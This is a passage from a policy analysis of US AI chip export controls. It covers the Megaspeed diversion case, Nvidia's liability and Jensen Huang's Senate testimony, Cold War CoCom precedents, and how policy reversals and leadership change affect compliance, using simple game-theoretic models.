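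Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about its business. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the law firm matches every serial number to a working chip and lets BIS check the results, the census could settle most of the question. A total without serial numbers would be much weaker evidence, because someone can fill a rack with equipment that doesn't work, such as the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case.

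By late November, Bot Mutiny had found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. The public record doesn't establish how many chips, if any, left its data centres, or whether its managers knew.

The case shows how a company can spread its business so that no single government sees all of it. The company was in Singapore, but its chips were elsewhere, many of them in Malaysia, which had no duty to enforce American conditions. The United States had set those conditions but needed both countries' help to investigate. It was also slow to act. BIS can list a company because of a risk, without proving a breach, but it listed Megaspeed only 17 months after its agents visited the company. The Justice Department may have wanted to protect its investigation, but by then Alice Huang already knew about it. The listing also came only after the scandal and criticism from Congress, so host states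 aren't the only ones that act under pressure.

### A licence requirement for five countries

BIS announced the licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil a week before it listed Megaspeed. While the Entity List punishes named companies, the licence requirement also affects firms under no suspicion, such as a Malaysian hospital group that wants two servers. For a company that could previously buy chips freely, the added cost and delay have much the same effect as a penalty, although the requirement isn't a ban and BIS describes it as a response to a high risk of diversion, not a punishment.

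One argument for the requirement is that a host government can raid warehouses, demand bank records and make data centres name their customers, which BIS can't do. If the whole country loses when a few firms cheat, the government has a reason to use these powers, and honest firms have a reason to report the dishonest ones. The economist Joseph Stiglitz made a similar argument in 1990 about banks that lend to groups of villagers who are responsible for each other's debts. The villagers know more than the bank about who is likely to repay, and the shared debt gives them a reason to watch each other.

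The requirement also lets BIS learn who wants chips before the chips arrive. When Malaysian companies could import chips without a licence, BIS had no list of who held them. It can now also refuse a firm's next application if the firm misuses its last shipment.

The argument fails if policing makes no difference to how Washington treats the country. Now that the requirement is in force, u in the earlier formula equals 1, and v is the chance that the requirement will stay even if the government polices well. With the same $500 million loss and $50 million cost, the government should police only if it expects policing to create at least a 10 percent chance that the requirement will be lifted. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice and left open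 how it would measure success. A Brazilian official who reads the rule won't learn what Brazil did wrong or how it can get off the list.

Honest firms have a similar problem. The repeat buyer in the earlier example gained $2.5 million a year from American supply and would comply if its discount factor was at least 0.89. If licensing costs it $1 million a year in delays and legal fees, its gain falls to $1.5 million and the discount factor it needs rises to 0.93. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 that had done nothing wrong would have kept its conditions before the rule but would now break them.

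Better detection could reverse this effect. If licensing also raises the chance of punishment from 20 to about 30 percent, the same firm has at least as much reason to comply as before. The result depends on whether BIS uses the applications to inspect more recipients or merely takes longer to approve exports.

Because companies with American headquarters are exempt, a careful Malaysian operator will have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in Malaysia will not. The Malaysian firm can't earn the exemption through good conduct.

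It is too early to know how host governments will respond. Malaysia's ministry announced its November checks when it already expected new controls, which supports the claim that the threat of restrictions makes governments act. But the ministry was trying to avoid or soften a restriction that had not yet been imposed. BIS could preserve the incentive to act by stating what each country must do to have the requirement lifted, such as requiring data centres to disclose their customers or sharing customs records.

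### Nvidia and its customers' customers

American officials also rely on Nvidia, which earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or goes on to Shenzhen. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware. If a buyer resells a chip illegally, Nvidia is generally liable only if it knew or deliberately ignored warning signs. A seller that does the ordinary checks can still have an incentive not to look further.

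Suppose a seller would earn $30 million on an order that has a 10 percent chance of ending in diversion. A thorough investigation costs $1 million and would always reveal any plan to divert the chips, and the seller would then cancel the order. Investigating therefore costs the seller an average of $4 million, including $3 million in lost profit. If the seller doesn't investigate and the buyer diverts the chips, prosecutors have a 5 percent chance of proving that the seller knew, and the penalty is $300 million. The expected penalty is only 0.1 × 0.05 × 300, or $1.5 million, so the seller is better off not investigating. If the seller were liable for every diversion that the authorities detected, and they detected a quarter of them, the expected penalty would rise to $7.5 million and the seller would be better off investigating.

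If sellers were liable even for violations they did not know about, they might refuse to supply small foreign buyers or charge them more to cover the risk.

Nvidia does more than the minimum in some respects. Teoh reports that it requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. It also sends staff to some sites. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a smuggling broker whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia. But the staff came to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly, not to look for missing chips.

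Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang consistently said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

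Huang insisted Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted chips. He said the problem lay "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating the company and its affiliates.

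Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. He said that when Nvidia later tried to inspect Megaspeed's equipment, Nvidia's staff got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia won't sell to in June 2025, a month after investigators had asked for Nvidia's sales records.

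A customer that is under investigation and won't open its boxes is a clear warning sign. Whether Nvidia broke the law depends on what it sold after it recognised the warning signs, and the hearing didn't establish that. Huang's defence is plausible for chips that passed through several resellers. It is weaker for Megaspeed, which Nvidia reportedly supplied directly as well as through a server builder, according to Epoch AI.

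Huang's personal conduct complicated the defence. He acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly link to Chinese intelligence, and said he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about it. He said he had given her no sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy. According to the Korea Times, Teter's testimony the day before had contradicted Huang's.

The committee's leaders disagreed with Huang about where the problem lay. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused him of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had let him do it. Tim Scott, the Republican chair, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The worked example suggests that a company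 can't be trusted without such oversight if its liability depends on what it knows, even if nobody there wants chips to reach China.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and CoCom

During the Cold War, the United States faced a similar problem with its closest allies. In 1949 it helped create the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept military and other sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members included Japan and most of NATO. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article that compares CoCom with today's controls on China, calls it an informal "gentlemen's agreement". The members drew up common lists of banned goods, but each government enforced them against its own firms under its own law.

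In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The exporters described the machines as simpler models that CoCom allowed. The propellers made Soviet submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track, although the submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

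Japan's law already forbade the sale, so a gap in the law can't explain the failure. A former employee of the trading company that arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japan's trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine about it and at first accepted the company's denial. The ministry may have lacked the skill to detect false paperwork, or it may not have wanted to investigate an important exporter closely. It acted in 1987, after the United States had taken up the case.

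The ministry then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Two of the parent company's top executives resigned. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $16,000) and gave two of its managers suspended prison sentences. The sale had been worth roughly $17 million. If a tenth of that was profit, a fine of this size would deter the company only if the chance of punishment was above 99 percent.

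American sanctions cost the companies more. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred their parent companies from US government contracts, with some exceptions. Japan and Norway also strengthened their export laws, and Japan raised its maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five.

The episode supports the view that outside pressure makes governments police their firms. But Congress punished only the companies involved, so Japanese firms that had kept CoCom's rules didn't lose their American customers. Japan still had strong reasons to respond, because it depended on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. A country-wide penalty might have achieved no more and caused more resentment.

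*Hard Then, Harder Now* warns that such resentment builds up. As CoCom's lists grew, they became harder to enforce and gave members more reason to defect. When the United States tried to control its allies' firms directly, it caused political crises within its alliances. The article argues that cooperation will be harder now because America's partners have more trade with China to lose and feel less threatened by China than they did by the Soviet Union.

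The five countries on BIS's list have even less reason to cooperate than CoCom's members did. Japan had helped write the rules that Toshiba Machine broke, whereas Malaysia had no vote on the American chip rules and says it doesn't enforce them. Smith and Udis write that the countries targeted by export controls aren't willing parties to the agreement and tend to see the controls as hypocritical. Malaysia would have to turn away Chinese customers to satisfy the chip controls, even though it isn't their target. A permit law that Malaysia adopted for its own reasons might last longer than one it adopted because the United States asked.

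## What a change of government does to commitments

Malaysia's next government could repeal the permit requirement for AI chip exports or quietly stop enforcing it. The next American president could also drop the licence terms that Malaysian companies must now meet. New leaders often have different supporters and aims from those who made the promises. A recipient might therefore break its conditions because its own government has changed, or because it expects Washington to change the terms before the benefits of compliance arrive.

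### Punishing the leader instead of the country

When a government breaks an agreement, its partners can stop cooperating with the country indefinitely or only until the leader responsible leaves office. The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith analyse the second policy in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005). In their model, two states repeatedly decide how much to cooperate, and neither can observe the other's conduct perfectly. If one catches the other's leader cheating, it refuses to cooperate with that leader again but will deal with a successor.

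Citizens can then restore cooperation by removing the leader, and they do so if removal costs them less than the cooperation is worth. Suppose American chips are worth $500 million a year more to a country than its alternatives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permanent cut-off starting next year would cost the country $4.5 billion. If voters can replace the leader at an election for less than that, they have good reason to do so, which gives a leader who wants to stay in power good reason to keep the conditions. If removing the leader would take an uprising that costs the country $10 billion, the citizens will put up with the cut-off instead.

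The threat should therefore restrain an elected prime minister more than a secure autocrat, who would stay in power even if the country lost the chips. It does little to restrain a leader who must step down soon anyway because of a term limit.

Smith had earlier described NATO's policy towards Serbia as aimed at its president, Slobodan Milošević. Ordinary Serbs suffered from it, but they could quickly restore normal relations by deposing him. McGillivray and Smith add in *Punishing the Prince* (2008) that punishing a leader in this way leaves room for future relations with pariah states. Permanently punishing the whole country would give a reforming successor nothing to gain.

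The theory also predicts that a new leader should make little difference to trade in a democracy, because voters can remove a leader who cheats before a quarrel does lasting damage. In an autocracy, a quarrel can depress trade for as long as the ruler stays in power, and a successor can revive it. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, tested this on trade between pairs of countries and found that it shifted more after a change of leader in autocracies than in democracies. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, reviews other studies that link new leaders both to more trade disputes and to the end of existing ones.

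These results fit the theory but don't establish that governments were punishing individual leaders. Trade would also shift if a new autocrat simply wanted different trading partners.

American chip policy also gives voters little reason to blame a particular leader. The licence requirement of November 2026 applies to five entire countries, and BIS has not suggested that it would lift the requirement if Malaysia had a new prime minister. Few voters are likely to choose a government based on its chip imports anyway.

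The argument may work better inside companies, where owners can dismiss managers. If Washington reliably restored a company's supply once the managers responsible had left, shareholders would have a reason to remove them. Washington's record is mixed. Congress punished Toshiba after two of its top executives had resigned, and BIS listed Megaspeed more than a year after its chief executive left, by the company's account. But prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, and Liaw has left its board. Washington has reason to be careful, because owners who ordered a diversion could dismiss a manager for show.

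### Alliances, trade and arms orders under new leaders

A new leader may also break commitments because they answer to different people than the previous leader did. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) uses bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 to test whether states left alliances before their scheduled end when a new leader drew support from different groups in society. This change in supporters was associated with early exits in autocracies but had no effect on the probability of an early exit in democracies.

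Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that democracies can be reliable despite changing leaders often, because elections and lawmaking procedures give their leaders fewer incentives and opportunities to change course. They found the same pattern in United Nations votes and economic sanctions. In trade, however, both democracies and autocracies were more likely to change policy when a leader with new supporters took over.

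Chip exports share features with both alliances and trade. Governments control them for military reasons, but the chips are commercial goods that earn companies a lot of money. The closest comparison is probably the arms trade, in which private companies also need their government's permission to sell.

Mehrl expected a country's existing arms suppliers to become more cautious when it got a new leader, since they wouldn't know what the leader intended to do with the weapons. He used data from 1950 to 2022 on pairs of buyers and suppliers with recent orders for major weapons, and checked whether the buyer placed at least one new order with that supplier in the year after its leader changed. He controlled for factors including each side's wealth, military spending and armed conflicts, and for lasting differences between the pairs.

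New leaders had no consistent effect on arms orders, even in autocracies where one person held most of the power. In Mehrl's most complete model, a change in the ruling coalition reduced the probability of an order by only 1.5 percent. Individual cases vary more than this average suggests. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, Russia and China kept supplying weapons, while Israel, South Korea and the Netherlands, which had supplied them in the previous five years, no longer appear in the records as suppliers.

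Mehrl suggests that suppliers may keep selling because arms give them influence over the new leader. The United States could keep supplying chips after an election in Malaysia or Brazil for the same reason. But an order shows only that both sides still want to trade. A new government could keep buying but stop policing re-exports, and Mehrl's data would show no change. He also studied new leaders in the buying country, whereas the recent upheavals in chip policy have come from the seller.

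### American reversals since January 2025

| Date | Change | Effect on access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again | Looser |
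| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China | Looser, at a price |
| 30 September 2025 | BIS extends its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own by half or more | Tighter |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends that extension for a year | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
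| 31 May 2026 | BIS states that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still need licences | Tighter in practice |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote computing, adds five countries and repeals the Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter |

Two of these changes loosened policies from the Biden years: the end of the Diffusion Rule, and the case-by-case review for the H200, which replaced a presumption of denial. But the Trump administration also reversed its own decisions. It let H20 sales resume three months after stopping them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A recipient who expected the terms to change only after elections would not have foreseen most of these changes. The core of the policy, a licence requirement for selling most advanced chips to China, has been in place since October 2022 and has survived a change of president.

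The Diffusion Rule was also slow to disappear. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The department called this a rescission, but the rule stayed in the regulations. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, so the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

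BIS sent a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the formal repeal came only in November. Until then, exporters had spent 18 months working with published requirements that BIS had told its staff to ignore. BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, Morrison Foerster notes.

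BIS explains that the Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 licence requirement covering the more powerful chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad into the section with the new worldwide licensing system. When the department stopped enforcing the new system, some exporters were unsure whether the old requirement still applied. The law firm article *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance of 31 May as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. By BIS's account the requirement never lapsed, so the guidance reversed some companies' practice without changing the law.

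Nobody has established how many chips the subsidiaries bought in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports a claim of hundreds of thousands, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the number as unclear. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice. This spared companies that had made an honest mistake, but it also let the customers of less careful sellers keep their chips, while a seller that had turned down a Tencent subsidiary in 2025 had lost the order.

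Payments to the government changed form as well. US export law forbids charging a fee for a licence application, which made the legality of the 15 percent arrangement of August 2025 uncertain. The administration instead collects its 25 percent on the H200 as a tariff when the chips pass through US customs.

Diplomacy and scandal explain some of the reversals. BIS suspended the September 2025 rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates after only six weeks, until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The administration had promised the suspension in a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, *Trade relations*). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November 2026 rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had temporarily stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive.

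*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, by the law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), argues that the swings in policy have a deeper cause: each tightening hurts companies that the government depends on for its technological lead. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 percent of the country's research and development, and early semiconductor makers sold only to NASA and the Defense Department, so companies had little reason to fight the government over sales to the Soviet Union. By 2024 the government's share of research and development funding had fallen to 19 percent. Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, so these companies lobbied hard against the controls.

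### Adding a survival rate to the repeat buyer's decision

The earlier condition for a repeat buyer assumed that the American terms would never change. Let s be the probability that the current terms, and the memory of who kept them, last into the next year. Assume that once they end, a recipient with a clean record gets the same treatment as one that cheated.

The advantage of having complied is then worth δs(b − a) today for next year, (δs)²(b − a) for the year after, and so on. The condition for compliance has the same form as before, with δs in place of δ:

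(1 − p)G ≤ p[F + δs(b − a)/(1 − δs)]

With the same numbers as before, a gain (G) of $5 million, a 20 percent chance of punishment (p), no fine (F) and an advantage of American supply (b − a) of $2.5 million a year, the recipient complied under permanent terms if δ was at least 8/9. Now δs must be at least 8/9. If δ is 0.95, s must be at least (8/9)/0.95, or about 0.94. If s is only 0.9, δs is 0.855 and the recipient breaks the condition, although it would have kept it under permanent terms because its δ is well above 8/9.

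| Survival rate (s) | Cost of a cut-off to the recipient | Chance of punishment needed without a fine | Fine needed if the chance is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $47.5 million | 10% | None |
| 0.94 | $20.9 million | 19% | None |
| 0.90 | $14.7 million | 25% | $5.3 million |
| 0.75 | $6.2 million | 45% | $13.8 million |
| 0.50 | $2.3 million | 69% | $17.7 million |

A survival rate of 0.94 would be hard to achieve in American politics, since it means the terms have about a 77 percent chance of surviving each four-year presidential term. Buyers of the H20, whose terms changed twice between April and July 2025, would probably have guessed a much lower figure. But the table also shows that enforcement can make up for moderate instability. At a survival rate of 0.9, raising the chance of punishment from 20 to 25 percent is about enough to compensate.

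The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that a policy change wipes out the value of a good record. A new administration may write new terms and still prefer customers that kept the old ones. If there is a 50 percent chance of this whenever the terms change, a survival rate of 0.9 has the same effect as one of 0.95, and the recipient complies. In this example, a 36 percent chance would be enough to make the recipient comply.

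Firms are also more likely to break the conditions when they expect tighter rules than when they expect looser ones. Suppose a reseller in Singapore thinks Washington will soon allow unrestricted sales to China. Its clean record will then be worth little, but so will smuggled chips, because Chinese buyers can wait a few months and buy legally. If it expects a complete ban instead, its record will be worth just as little, but the chips in its warehouse will become more valuable.

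A new policy usually does not erase old crimes. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so someone who diverts chips under a lenient administration may face trial under a strict one. Unstable policy therefore weakens the threat of fines and prison much less than it weakens the threat of losing supply.

### Lost trust or higher prices

If reversals destroy trust, breaches should increase after them. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the administration tightened its controls. The timing fits the idea that buyers and traders had stopped trusting American terms.

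Higher prices explain the same facts at least as well. The H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy, and without it more of them turned to the black market. Many of the smuggled chips were B200s, which Nvidia had only recently begun to ship in large numbers, so smugglers could hardly have sold many earlier. Most smugglers also had no licence or clean record to protect, so losing trust in the value of a good record should hardly have affected them.

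To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to study recipients that did have something to lose. They could compare licensed data centres before and after a reversal, at times when black-market prices were similar. If more of them broke their conditions after the reversal, lost trust would be the better explanation. No one has published such a comparison, and it would require BIS to release its inspection results.

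A buyer that loses trust may change its lawful behaviour first. If it expects another ban, it can stockpile while sales are legal and order more from Huawei without breaking any condition. Bloomfield and Gordon argue that China used the lenient periods to stockpile equipment lawfully and to rent advanced chips remotely. They also cite Federal Reserve research which found that Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with others after the controls. Each of these steps improves the buyer's outside option (*a*), which weakens later threats to cut it off.

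Criminal enforcement has been much steadier than licensing policy. The alleged plan to buy 750 servers and the first investigation of Megaspeed date from Joe Biden's presidency, while the arrests and the Entity List entry came under President Trump. The looser licensing policy did not bring an amnesty, and the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales.

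Recipients therefore have better evidence that the US government will act on past breaches than that it will reward past compliance. The prosecutions should still worry anyone who might go to prison, but they give a careful data-centre operator little reason to expect that ten years of compliance will earn it anything.

### Making the controls last

Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter export controls with tax credits for research in the industries that lose sales. The credits would offset part of American companies' losses, so the companies would have less reason to lobby against the controls and could keep investing in new technology. The Federal Reserve researchers found that chip controls had reduced American companies' market value by more than $150 billion.

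One objection is that chip factories are already working at full capacity, so Nvidia can sell other customers any chips it can't sell to China. Bloomfield and Gordon agree that this may be true in the short run, but reply that companies plan research around the size of their future market. They also partly accept the complaint that the credits would be a handout to some of the world's richest companies. They answer that controls defeat their own purpose if they weaken American research, and that the government can aim the credits at research instead of profits.

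The credits would probably reduce one source of instability, but they would do less about presidents who use chips in diplomacy, as Trump did in the trade deal with China and when his administration eased the terms for the UAE. A tax credit also needs continued support from Congress, and companies that doubted it would last would have reason to keep lobbying.

Congress is trying the more direct method of writing the controls into law. A president, who can abandon a regulation with a press release, would need a majority in both chambers to repeal them. By 9 December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which together would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block chip exports to China, much as it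 can with arms sales.

Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the bill's China provisions. This is what Fearon's argument about bargaining would lead us to expect, since the longer terms will last, the more they are worth fighting over beforehand.

Even a law depends on a president who is willing to enforce it. Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by January 2025 or face a ban, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. The GAO decision shows how an agency can treat binding rules the same way.

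A lasting restriction gives recipients less reason to comply than a lasting offer of supply. If Congress permanently bans Blackwell sales to China, the policy will be more predictable, but Chinese companies will have no future Blackwell purchases to lose by misusing the chips they hold. The survival rate in the formula measures whether a recipient that behaves well can count on receiving more, so a stable licensing system for Malaysian data centres would raise it but a stable ban on China would not.

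It makes sense to leave BIS some discretion, because chips change faster than laws do. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below the limits, and BIS took a year to close the gap by regulation. Congress might have taken longer. BIS also needs to be able to reward companies with good records and punish those with bad ones, which it couldn't do if the law fixed every company's access in advance.

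BIS could keep its discretion over technical limits and still promise not to withdraw supply suddenly from recipients with clean records. In November 2026 it filed its rule for public inspection on the 16th and put it into force on the 19th, although existing data-centre operators got 90 days to apply for a licence. If BIS instead guaranteed four years of supply on the present terms, and those terms had a 90 percent chance of surviving each year after that, the cost of a cut-off in the numerical example would rise from $14.7 million to $20.8 million, just enough to make the recipient comply.

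A guarantee with a fixed end date would stop working as the date approached. With three years left, the cost of a cut-off would be $19.4 million, which is slightly too little. BIS would therefore have to renew the guarantee every year, so that a recipient in good standing always had four years left. A new president could still break the guarantee, but would have to do so openly, to companies that had done nothing wrong. The guarantee would cover only companies that kept their conditions, so BIS could still cut off those that broke them.
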